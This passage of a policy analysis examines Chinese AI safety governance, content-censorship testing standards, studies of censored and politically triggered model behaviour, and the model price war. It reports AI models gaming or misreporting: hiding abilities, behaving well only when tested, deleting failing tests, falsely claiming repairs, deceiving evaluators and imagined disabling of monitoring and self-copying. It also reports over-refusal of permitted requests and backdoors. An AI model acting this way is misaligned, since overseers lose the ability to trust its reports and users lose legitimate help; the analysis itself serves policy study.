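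The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) collects reactions to the essay. Matt Sheehan calls its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Other readers may take it as the journal's own view and see no change of policy. The translation is also disputed. The Chinese term 智能爆发 can mean an "intelligence explosion", the English phrase for runaway self-improvement, but some Chinese readers understand it more loosely as a burst of progress. The looser reading makes the sentence less dramatic but doesn't affect the words about diverging goals and human survival.

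The doubters can find better support in the essay's remedies, which don't include asking anyone to slow down. Qing Yuan wants China and other countries to develop and share tools that detect risks, trace vulnerabilities and identify deepfakes. Qing Yuan also wants governments to set up monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and to draw red lines, though the essay doesn't specify where. Industry, in Qing Yuan's view, should keep room to experiment.

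The essay recommends that international cooperation start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. This may be sensible diplomacy between governments that distrust each other, but it leaves loss of control until later. The warning about human survival takes up one sentence. Much of the rest of the essay argues for a larger role for developing countries and the United Nations, and against export controls. It is convenient for that argument to say that no country can contain the danger alone, though Qing Yuan may still believe it.

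### A low priority, and no slowdown

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, was less concerned about loss of control a year earlier. On 24 November 2025 it published a report that ranks AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them. According to AI Safety in China's summary, CAICT rated loss of control over AGI as very severe but unlikely in the near term, and gave it medium-to-low priority. Data leaks from customer-service chatbots ranked higher, at medium, because they are likely to happen, though they do less damage.

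CAICT took loss of control seriously enough to recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it. Under CAICT's own method, the risk should also move up the ranking as evidence builds up, and the cases in Framework 3.0 are such evidence. CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026, which suggests that it had begun to adjust. But the method is flawed because it favours harms that are already common. A risk that arrives through a sudden leap, as in Framework 2.0, could stay near the bottom of the list until the leap has happened.

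In September 2026, the same month as Framework 3.0, Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, proposed a coordinated slowdown of frontier development. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". President Trump also opposed a slowdown, and wrote before his summit with Xi that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. The two governments then arranged a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, but neither agreed to a slowdown.

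Beijing's warnings may be sincere even though it refused the proposal to pause. In the race models, a country that is behind may refuse to pause even if it believes in the danger, and this proposal came from one of the leading American companies. But the refusal makes it less likely that fear of losing control will lead the party to slow development. Officials also had a more immediate worry. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reported. That fear gives the government a reason to want better defences, and probably better models of its own.

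### Which duties carry penalties

A company that ignores Framework 3.0 breaks no law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, told the state broadcaster that the framework is guidance, but that regulators can still measure companies against it, in an interview that 杭州网 republished as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen also expects companies that follow it to gain their customers' trust. Both are real incentives, but a company still can't tell from them what will happen if it skips the tests for deception. The emergency guidelines that TC260 released in September 2025 have a similar gap. They set out how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents, but according to AI Safety in China they don't explicitly address frontier risks.

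| Text | What it asks of developers | Consequence of ignoring it | Bearing on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | File and complete a security assessment before public launch | Warning, order to correct, suspension of the service, penalties under other laws | Slight, as the assessment mainly covers forbidden content |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | Mark AI-generated content | Penalties under existing laws | None |
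| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law, 2025 | Nothing new | None | None |
| Emergency response guidelines, 2025 | Classify, grade and respond to incidents | None of their own | Indirect |
| Agent guidelines, 2026 | Detect, block and recover from improper behaviour; leave final decisions to the user | None of their own, though regulators can require tests and recalls in sensitive sectors | Direct |
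| Frameworks 1.0 to 3.0 | Guard against loss of control, along with many other risks | None, though regulators may use them as a yardstick | Direct |

The duties that carry penalties have the least to do with loss of control. Sheehan and Singer say this is because the party's top priority, controlling politically sensitive content, has driven China's binding AI rules so far. They don't expect that to change.

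The best reason to take the voluntary texts seriously is that China tends to turn guidance into binding standards faster than the United States does. TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after Framework 1.0, and some of those standards had taken effect within about a year. Ten days after Framework 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. But the first standards to take effect covered labels, which are easy to specify and check and serve the party's interest in controlling information. A standard for whether a model hides its abilities would need a reliable test, and Framework 3.0 itself describes models that defeat tests.

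In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's technical support centre acknowledged that China still lacks routine professional testing of models' safety guardrails and for contaminated training data and hidden backdoors. Another official in the same report describes a system that combines companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and regulators' spot checks, so much would depend on what companies report about themselves.

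A general AI law could turn some of this into legal duties. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative programmes were vaguer. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation. In early November the planning agency, the NDRC, said that China would accelerate AI legislation and write safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. According to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), the planned law would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important applications. AiSeek found no timetable for the rules. Covering development as well as deployment would be a substantial change, because filing now begins only when a company offers a model to the public.

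Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of the two groups that wrote model AI laws, has outlined a stricter system in an essay that AI Safety in China summarised. He argues that the law should cover an AI system from design and training through to retirement, and he rejects developing first and regulating later. Once a general law exists, he would add a "safety valve" that lets the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of a particular high-risk technology, under strict conditions to prevent abuse.

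Such a power would give officials a clear basis for stopping an agent that exists only on its developer's computers, but it would help little unless developers also had to report dangerous results or let inspectors in. Zhou also acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether to pass a general law.

TC260 warned about recursive self-improvement in September. jacquesthibs reports that by November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". None of the duties in the table would require either company to ask permission before trying it in-house. If the authorities told Zhipu to show, before training began, that it could interrupt such a system, that would be much stronger evidence of concern than another document.

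### The comparison with climate policy

Statements of this kind have preceded action in China at least once. Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that Chinese leaders long treated climate change as a foreign demand, then adopted it as a priority of their own. China helped found the United Nations' climate science panel in 1988 but resisted binding limits on emissions because its power grid could barely keep up with its factories. As late as 2007, President Hu Jintao said that rich countries should cut emissions first and that development was the priority for poorer ones. Some Chinese commentators spoke of a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold China back, much like the phrase "Cold War playbook" in September 2026.

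Chan traces the change to a domestic assessment, published in 2006, that took twelve government agencies four years. It found that climate change was already threatening China's ecosystems and food supply through worse droughts and other damage. In 2011 the government put clean technology at the centre of its five-year plan, and the talk of conspiracy stopped. Chan concludes that Chinese policymakers will take large AI risks seriously when they see them as a danger to China, even if they don't believe that superintelligence is close.

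Officials in Beijing are likely to take a warning from Zhou Bowen or Andrew Yao more seriously than one from Anthropic. Framework 3.0 is at least a Chinese document about a shared danger, but it comes from one standards committee and its partners, and its cases of misbehaviour come from industry reports. A joint study of how Chinese models behave, conducted by a dozen ministries, would be closer to the 2006 climate assessment.

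The parallel is weaker on incentives. China imports more oil and gas than any other country, so wind and solar power made its energy supply more secure and also gave it an export industry. Chan replies that energy security can't explain why China is also moving away from coal, which it has in abundance. That reply has some merit, but even a government that cared only about growth could have reasons to build solar panels. Checking whether a model deceives its evaluators takes time and produces little that a company can sell, unless customers start to demand proof.

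The larger difference is timing. The turning point that Chan describes came about twenty years after the climate panel was founded, and China's emissions kept rising for more than a decade after that. Late action on climate can still help a great deal because the damage builds up slowly. But if an AI system has disabled its monitoring and copied itself elsewhere before a government is convinced of the danger, the government may no longer be able to switch it off.

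## Content rules and their effect on safety work

Chinese developers already have to test their models before a public launch, and they do so on a large scale. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that run on already filed models had completed a simpler registration with local offices.

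The tests are mostly about content, and people disagree about how this affects misalignment risk. Content work might crowd out alignment work, because it takes staff time and encourages managers to treat safety as a formality. It might also build up testing teams, records and release checks that regulators could later use for other risks.

### What a developer has to pass

The tests follow a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. Its GB/T designation (GB/T 45654-2025) means it is recommended rather than mandatory. But it is intended to support filing, so a company that ignores it may be unable to sell its product in China. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax all helped draft it. The figures below come from CSET's translation, whose editors think it unclear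 how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts given intense competition and the rapid release of new models.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", which include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The remaining two are gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness in sensitive services such as medical advice. None of the 31 covers a model that deceives its developer, acts without permission or resists being shut down.

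The wording is vague, but sample questions suggest how strictly a company might read it. The China Media Project, a research group on Chinese media and propaganda, examined a set that one of the bodies behind the standard helped write. In these questions, advocating human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation counts as undermining national unity.

A company first samples each source of training data, before and after collecting from it, and drops the source if too much of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". It then filters the remaining data, draws up a list of keywords and several banks of test questions, and tests the model.

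| Step | Minimum or limit | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Check each data source | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy material | Before and after collection |
| Check the filtered data | 96% clean in a manual sample of 4,000 items; 98% clean in an automated sample of a tenth of the data | Before training |
| Keyword list | 10,000 entries, with at least 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination | Updated weekly |
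| General test | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks; 90% of answers acceptable in a sample of 1,000 | Questions updated monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions; at least 95% refused in a sample of 300 | Questions updated monthly |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions; at most 5% refused in a sample of 300 | Questions updated monthly |

The 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass rate are in the main text of the standard. Most of the other numbers are in an appendix of reference methods, so companies may have some freedom to test in other ways. They must repeat their safety assessment after every important update.

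The questions a model should answer cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, so a chatbot that refuses every question about China will fail. The developer has to teach it acceptable answers as well as refusals. The 90% pass rate applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a company has to build the restrictions into the model and can't pass by adding a filter that catches bad answers before they reach the user.

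### How a model learns to comply

Filtering the training data removes some forbidden material but can't remove all of it, because a model trained on texts about modern Chinese history will learn a good deal about 1989. The developer therefore fine-tunes the model by training it further on examples of good and bad answers. At least one reviewer has to approve each safety example. Engineers test the model on the question bank, train it to correct its failures and test it again. Once the service is live, the company uses keyword lists and classifiers (small models that sort text into categories) to check what users type, and suspends users who keep entering forbidden material.

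Engineers use many of the same methods against misalignment. To stop a coding agent from deleting tests that fail, for example, a company could collect records of the agent doing this, fine-tune it on better behaviour, monitor its actions with a classifier, and test it again after each update. The standard also calls for regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. These checks are the part of the standard closest to alignment research, because ordinary tests miss backdoors.

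Misalignment can be harder to detect than a breach of the content rules. A reviewer can usually recognise a forbidden answer by reading it, but an agent's false report that it has repaired a program reads just like a true one, so the reviewer has to check what the agent did. A model might also recognise that it is being tested, behave well for all 1,000 questions and act differently later. A high score in the content test is therefore poor evidence of alignment, even when the developer earned it honestly.

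Content training may not reliably prevent even forbidden content. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models from China, the United States and the open-weight community, and found that the strictest were not the hardest to trick. The refusal test in the standard uses plain questions, which are easier for a model to refuse than a determined user's attempts to trick it.

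Liu and colleagues also changed one detail of a request at a time. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the same political activity took place in China than when it took place abroad or in a fictional country. They were more sensitive to whether a request would help people organise than to which side it favoured, and often refused to help with peaceful pro-government rallies. Earlier researchers found a similar pattern in Chinese internet censorship, which tolerates some criticism but suppresses collective action. The resemblance suggests that developers have carried over the state's priorities in some detail. However, Liu and colleagues note that they can't show that regulation caused the models' pattern of refusals, because the models also differ in their training data and design.

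### Does content work crowd out alignment work?

Part of the case that content rules crowd out safety work comes from interviews at the World AI Conference in July 2026. Graylin and colleagues report that Alvin Graylin's contacts described safety as a matter of compliance and said developers already find the existing rules burdensome. Several also blamed American chip restrictions, which they said leave laboratories with too little computing power for testing. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but it is a plausible alternative explanation for the neglect of safety work.

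The tests themselves probably take little of a large company's staff time. A text model needs manual checks of about 4,000 training items, 1,000 general answers and 600 answers to the refusal questions. If each takes two minutes, that is 187 hours, or less than five weeks' work for one person. Writing the fine-tuning examples and monitoring live conversations must take far longer. It is unclear how much staff time content work takes from alignment work, because developers generally don't publish how many people work on each.

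There is better evidence that developers concentrate on the risks they fear being punished for. In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), who work for the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom, gave 14 Chinese models risky questions based on the standard's categories. Every model refused at least 86% of the questions about violations of official values, but none refused more than 60% of the discriminatory questions. DeepSeek R1 refused 94% of the questions about official values and 32% of the discriminatory ones.

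Both groups of risks are on the official list, and the reference methods call for at least 50 test questions on each risk. Discriminatory requests may be harder to recognise, and the models date from early 2025 or before. Still, the result is roughly what the multitask model would predict if a political mistake harms a company much more than a sexist one. A risk that isn't on the list, such as deception, would probably get even less attention.

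Language may matter in a similar way. In *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report, Colville, Yang and colleagues found that several Chinese models were easier to trick into giving dangerous information in English than in Chinese. The standard calls for test questions in every language a service supports, but a Chinese regulator is likely to look hardest at the Chinese answers. The difference could also come from the training data.

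Safety work can fall behind even where no content rules apply. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. That finding comes from a project that monitors developers worldwide, so Chinese censorship can't fully explain the stagnation.

The more convincing version of the claim is about authority within a company. An engineer who needs another week to fix forbidden answers can cite the filing rules, but no such rule helps one who wants another month to find out whether an agent deceives its testers. The second engineer has to persuade a manager who is watching eight competitors. This would be true even if the two engineers never competed for the same staff or computers.

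### Could the same machinery test for other risks?

Filing requires companies to produce test results before public release, a checkpoint that most governments lack. A developer that has passed filing also has records of earlier results, a routine for retesting after updates, and staff who write test questions. The CAC could in principle add questions about agents that hide what they have done, and developers would not have to build a testing department from scratch.

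CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tests AI for more than forbidden content. Its safety benchmark began in April 2024 with topics that included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. A 2025 update covered only hallucinations, and Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, concluded that the benchmark was shrinking. He later corrected himself because he had missed CAICT's tests of coding models. The 2026 programme also includes tests of coding models, AI smartphones and the platforms companies use to develop large models.

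The Shanghai AI Laboratory is weaker evidence than it seems that content rules help safety work. Paul Triolo reports that the lab now treats safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's development and no longer mainly as content moderation. But its skill in testing comes from building large models and would probably exist without the content rules.

The technology news site ITBear reported in July 2026 that a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents had entered the planning stage. If the standard made companies test whether agents deceive their users or exceed their permissions, it would be the best evidence yet that content rules helped lead to more useful rules. However, the report emphasises network and data security, and a standard could cover both thoroughly without requiring tests for deception.

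The record since filing began in 2023 is discouraging. The 2025 standard could have widened filing, but the changes from an earlier draft added detail about personal information and copyright instead. Zhang Linghan, a law professor listed among the standard's main drafters, told the Simon Institute that China's frontier AI rules don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. According to ChinAI's account of the interview, the system depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

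Content rules can crowd out developers' safety work now and still build capacity that regulators could use later. At present, the rules give developers little reason to work on alignment.

### Censorship in a model's reasoning

Content rules could also make misalignment harder to detect. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group tested the full version of DeepSeek R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk". ChinAI's summary gives no sample size and doesn't describe the prompts, so the 6% is hard to interpret, though it would be surprisingly low if the prompts were about Chinese politics.

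If regulators treat a model's reasoning as content, developers will have a reason to train forbidden subjects out of it. The reasoning would then be a less reliable guide to what the model is doing, and a model that has learned to leave out some things might learn to leave out others. Nobody has shown that Chinese rules cause this, but *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) cites earlier research that found suppressed or rewritten reasoning on sensitive topics in DeepSeek R1.

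*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (CrowdStrike, 2025) found that DeepSeek R1 refused 45% of the time when asked to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The model's visible reasoning revealed that it had often planned the code in detail before refusing, and had sometimes noted that the group was sensitive. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, ran the downloaded model without DeepSeek's app or filters, so the refusals came from the model itself.

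Restrictions of this kind are hard to remove completely. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies in several languages, with case studies of Alibaba's Qwen family and Moonshot's Kimi K2. They included products that other developers had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of official guidance. Even "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek still gave some slanted answers. The study is qualitative, so it shows that the slant is widespread but not how often a user would encounter it. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which has a professional interest in foreign propaganda, paid for the study. The findings matter for misalignment because a developer who downloads a model can struggle to undo what someone else trained into it, whether or not the training was political.

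### Does withholding facts make a model less honest elsewhere?

Casademunt and colleagues found that censored models often retain facts that their answers deny. They wrote 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, chose 100 that a Qwen3 model answered least accurately, and kept 90 of them for the main test. The models usually gave false or evasive answers but sometimes gave true ones. When a model evaluated one of its own answers, presented as another model's, it detected falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored American model did.

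Training on general honesty, with no examples about China, brought out much of the hidden knowledge. Over ten attempts at each question, one small Qwen model's answers included 26% of the relevant facts before this training and 73% after it. Honesty about ordinary subjects evidently spread to political ones. However, training on ordinary chat also helped somewhat, so part of the gain may come from the model losing the effects of its censorship training. Casademunt and colleagues didn't test whether dishonesty about politics spreads to ordinary subjects.

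CrowdStrike's main experiment comes closer to an answer. The researchers gave DeepSeek R1 50 coding tasks, each paired with 121 descriptions of the customer that were irrelevant to the task, such as "a financial institution based in Tibet". They repeated each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another AI model graded the code for security flaws, with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also graded.

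CrowdStrike found that 19% of the code was vulnerable without a description, compared with 27.2% when the description was of an industrial control system based in Tibet. The company calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight percentage points. Chance has probably inflated the effect, because it is the largest that CrowdStrike highlights out of 121 descriptions, each tested with only 250 answers. Its weaker claim that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong made the code significantly less secure is more believable.

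The cause is much less certain. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write bad code. It suggests emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others, but says it doesn't have enough information to tell. The choice of descriptions also makes the cause harder to identify, because every place or group on the list except the United States is politically charged. The model may have been reacting to an unusual setting rather than to one that Beijing dislikes. Including a few remote but uncontroversial places, such as Bolivia or Greenland, would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

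Other experiments show that emergent misalignment can affect honesty. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports an overall deception rate of 34% for a small Llama model fine-tuned on severely wrong medical answers, compared with 22% for a copy trained on normal ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that adding only 1–5% misaligned examples to a clean training set produces substantial dishonesty. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) predicts, by analogy rather than measurement, that models which learn to deny having preferences should become less honest in general.

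Training a model to censor political topics may not have the same effect as training it on bad medical advice. A model can refuse to discuss Tiananmen without lying, just as an American model can refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. False answers are the worrying cases. For example, the China Media Project reported that Zhipu's GLM-4.5 said Taiwan never had a "democratization process". Training a model to give such answers rewards it for contradicting what it has learned. Developers can't always avoid this by training the model to refuse, because the standard calls for answers as well as refusals on many Chinese subjects.

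Low honesty scores for Chinese models wouldn't by themselves show that censorship makes models less honest, because many uncensored models also score poorly. The MASK test uses 1,000 scenarios that pressure a model to contradict what it has learned. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists scores of around 45% for Meta's Code World Model and most of the models compared with it, and 88% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, which covers 15 developers worldwide, found only four models above 80.

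None of these studies compares two copies of the same model that differ only in whether they had content training. The experiment would be fairly cheap. A researcher could take an open-weight model before its final fine-tuning, train one copy to pass the Chinese content test and the other on the same amount of ordinary conversation, and test both on MASK and on coding tasks where the easiest way to succeed is to cheat. If the first copy lied about its code more often, content rules would be raising misalignment risk directly, apart from any effect on the developer's staff time.

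## The price war as evidence on state restraint

Chinese developers have repeatedly slashed the prices of their models since May 2024. Beijing's response is some evidence of whether it uses its power to make them all follow the same rule.

### Sixteen days in May 2024

Developers charge business customers by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Input tokens are the text a customer sends to the model, and output tokens are the text the model writes back.

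DeepSeek started the price war on 6 May 2024 by launching its V2 model at 1 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. At the time, Baidu charged 120 yuan per million output tokens for its Wenxin 4.0 model, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. Zhipu and ByteDance responded within days. On 21 May Alibaba undercut ByteDance, and four hours later Baidu made two of its lighter models free. Tencent followed the next day.

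| Date in 2024 | Model | Yuan per million tokens before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek-V2 | New model | 1 for input, 2 for output |
| 11 May | Zhipu GLM-3-Turbo | 5 | 1 |
| 15 May | ByteDance Doubao Pro | Newly announced price | 0.8 |
| 21 May | Alibaba Qwen-Long (input) | 20 | 0.5 |
| 21 May | Baidu Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | Paid | Free |
| 22 May | Tencent Hunyuan-Pro (input) | Reported only as a percentage | 70% lower |

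A Reuters report in BusinessLIVE (2024) gives the same figures for Alibaba, and Yicai's *Baidu Follows Alibaba’s Steep LLM Price Cut* specifies that they apply to input. *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War* (Zheng, 2024) reports Tencent's 70% cut, but the South China Morning Post notes that the output price stayed the same.

Suppose a company uses Qwen-Long to read 10,000 contracts a month, each 5,000 tokens long, for a total of 50 million input tokens. It would have paid 1,000 yuan (about $140) a month for that input before 21 May and 25 yuan afterwards. Output was charged separately. The same input would have cost 40 yuan with Doubao Pro and 50 yuan with DeepSeek-V2.

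Some of the advertised discounts were less impressive than they looked. *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) and Reuters reported ByteDance's claim that Doubao Pro was 99.3% cheaper than the industry average. Doubao Pro's price of 0.8 yuan is 99.3% below 114 yuan, so ByteDance's "average" was close to what Baidu charged for output from Wenxin 4.0. Until four days earlier, Zhipu had been charging only 5 yuan for its cheaper model.

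Zhang Junlin, a research head at the social media company Sina Weibo, told Yicai that once one internet company cuts prices, the others have to follow or fall behind. He thought the models had become too similar for anyone to charge much more. Large companies, unlike start-ups, could also use cheap models to attract customers to their cloud services. Lee Kai-Fu's start-up 01.AI refused to join in and kept its newest model at 20 yuan. TechNode (2024) reported that Zhipu cut prices again in June, although its chief executive insisted this was not "a simple price war".

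### What the authorities did

No regulator is publicly known to have tried to stop the price cuts. Wang Fei and Wang Yuxia (2024) of CCID, a think tank under the industry ministry, attributed them to falling costs and competition for data and users. They expected start-ups to suffer and more companies to adopt AI. They recommended better models and an orderly market but did not ask for a minimum price.

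In July 2024, two months after the price war began, the party's Politburo took up involution, according to *'lowest price across the web' may constitute abuse of dominance*. Involution (*neijuan*) is self-defeating competition in which companies cut prices and margins without lasting gain. The word was barely used in China before 2020, according to CSIS's *Involution and Industry Self-Discipline*. It then came to describe a national problem, and Beijing began a campaign against involution.

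The campaign led to two legal changes that could matter for AI. In June 2025 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress revised the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, effective 15 October. According to INTA, a trademark association, the new version forbids online platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost. This ban doesn't cover a developer that lowers the price of its own model.

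The Price Law is more relevant, but its existing ban on predatory pricing covers only goods, according to experts quoted in China Daily's *Pricing law overhaul to ensure fair competition* (2025), so access to a model, which is a service, would probably fall outside it. A draft amendment published in July 2025 would extend the ban to services. It would prohibit companies from selling below cost to drive out competitors or monopolise a market, with exceptions for legitimate discounts, according to The Standard's *China releases draft law amendment to help curb price wars*.

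The State Council approved a draft in principle in autumn 2026, but it still had to pass the legislature. National Business Daily (2026) reported that the market regulator also plans separate rules on dumping and wants industry associations to write standards for calculating costs, which will matter a great deal for AI. *依法依规治理低价无序竞争* (Economic Daily, 2026), a commentary on the draft, distinguishes selling at a loss to eliminate rivals from price cuts that come from better technology, and approves of the latter. A developer with an efficient model could therefore keep cutting prices.

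The campaign came closest to AI in February 2026, when Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu were giving away money to attract people to their chatbots over the Lunar New Year. An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *China’s Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026) puts Alibaba's programme at 3 billion yuan, Tencent's at 1 billion and Baidu's at 500 million. On 13 February the market regulator summoned the four companies and three other platforms and warned them against cutthroat competition, according to Caixin's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (2026).

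The law firm CMS, in *China regulatory update* (2026), thinks the meeting may have been about the AI promotions. If so, it had little visible effect, since Alibaba announced an extension of its promotions four days later, according to Caixin's summary. Table.Media's *Subsidy battle* (2026) also concluded that Beijing was letting the companies carry on for the time being. In any case, the giveaways concerned chatbot apps rather than the prices businesses pay per token.

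In July 2026 the regulator listed its main actions against involution so far that year. It had fined seven platforms almost 3.6 billion yuan for failing to stop unlicensed food sellers, and made the haulage company Huolala stop using algorithms to push down freight rates. The list in Economic Information Daily (2026) includes no case about AI model prices, even though developers had just cut them steeply again.

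Chinese legal scholars Chen Bing and Dong Siyan (2025) of Nankai University favour this caution, arguing that regulators should be prudent and tolerant towards the market for large models and make full use of existing competition rules. They also want preventive antitrust measures, because they see both poor-quality competition and structural monopoly in the market.

### Property, cars and food delivery

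Even when Beijing tries to restrain competition, it doesn't always succeed. In *China's Economic Involution*, Ling Chen traces the problem to the central government's own targets. Local officials need growth, so they subsidise the industries that Beijing favours, including AI and electric vehicles. Too many companies enter, prices and profits fall, and officials respond to the weaker economy by investing even more.

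Property was easier to control. After the housing bubble burst, local governments set minimum prices and summoned developers that went below them. Prices still fell by 10–30%, depending on the city, but Ling Chen thinks the minimums prevented a worse fall. Local governments, homeowners and most surviving developers all wanted prices to hold, and state-owned companies had come to dominate the industry.

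The state had more trouble restraining price cuts in electric vehicles. Officials repeatedly told carmakers to end their price war, but the industry's profit margin fell from 7.8% in 2017 to 4.4% in 2025. Provinces supported their own carmakers with land, loans and subsidies, and the central government kept subsidising purchases while complaining about low prices. Ling Chen argues that businesses could not tell how serious Beijing was about stopping the price cuts.

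Food delivery is a closer comparison for AI models. Ling Chen considers it less complicated because regulators only have to contain a few large platforms, but it has still taken them a long time. The market regulator summoned the delivery companies in May and July 2025 and several of them again in February 2026, and it was still consulting on rules for delivery subsidies that summer.

Beijing can also easily put pressure on most of the leading model developers. The market regulator already summons Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, among other companies, and it could probably have slowed their price cuts if it had made that a priority. Beijing could probably also get the leading developers to follow a safety rule, at least if central officials enforced it themselves. A rule that relied on a city to discipline its own most promising start-up would face the same difficulty as the rule for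 cars.

Building data centres is more like the car industry, and it is the part of AI that the leadership has criticised. In July 2025 Xi complained that local governments always choose the same projects: AI, computing power and new energy cars. In August the planning agency promised to avoid "disorderly competition" in AI, Fortune (2025) reported, by which it meant provinces duplicating one another's investments. At the same briefing it promised more help for private companies that might become "dark horses", which does not suggest that it wants less rivalry between developers.

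### The market by late 2026

Prices have both fallen and risen since 2024. The price war intensified in January 2025 after new releases from DeepSeek and ByteDance, according to Fortune. By early 2026, demand for computing power was so high that Chinese developers were raising prices and withdrawing unlimited subscriptions (Fortune, 2026).

By contrast, DeepSeek released a cheap version of V4 in April, and on 22 May it cut the price of the stronger V4-Pro by 75%. Five days later the phone and car maker Xiaomi cut its prices by up to 99%, according to Caixin's *Xiaomi Slashes AI Model API Prices by 99% to Match DeepSeek* (2026). In June Tencent cut the price of one of its models by nearly 70%, MiniMax halved the price of its new M3 series, and Alibaba offered its newest model at half price, according to Jiang's *AI for less* (2026).

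Since then developers have followed different strategies. DeepSeek introduced cheaper off-peak rates in August and cut prices again in September. Moonshot emphasises performance instead, according to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026), an adaptation of a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost. Its Kimi K3 is expensive to run. Based on a test by an Nvidia distributor, Zhou estimates that renting the computing power to process a million input and a million output tokens would cost about $17.70, though Moonshot's own costs will differ.

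American companies also cut prices in 2026, so a price war is not peculiar to the Chinese system. Liu (2026) reported in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that OpenAI was reducing the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%.

China had over 200 large language models in May 2024, according to state media figures cited by Lim. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of nearly 1,000 by autumn 2026. But far fewer appear to be serious contenders. Graylin and colleagues report that more than 100 models were on show at the Shanghai conference in 2025 and that the number had fallen dramatically a year later. Consolidation has not noticeably eased competition among the remaining companies.

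The same account describes domestic revenue as weak, except from video generation. Chinese developers increasingly depend on foreign customers for growth. The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026), however, reports that Zhipu's revenue from selling access to its models rose sixtyfold in a year, and that Alibaba Cloud's token revenue grew more than fifteenfold in about six months. This growth is compatible with weak domestic revenue, since it may have started from a small base and the figures don't separate Chinese customers from foreign ones.

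Dependence on foreign customers could improve or reduce safety. A foreign bank might demand evidence that an agent won't exceed its permissions, which Chinese regulators don't currently require. Customers who choose a Chinese model because it is cheap may not ask for it.

### Do low prices mean less safety work?

The price cuts show that the party-state did not stop commercial rivalry between developers. They are much weaker evidence that it could not have done so, because cheap models suit a government that wants AI used throughout the economy. The cuts also do not show that developers did less to make their models safe.

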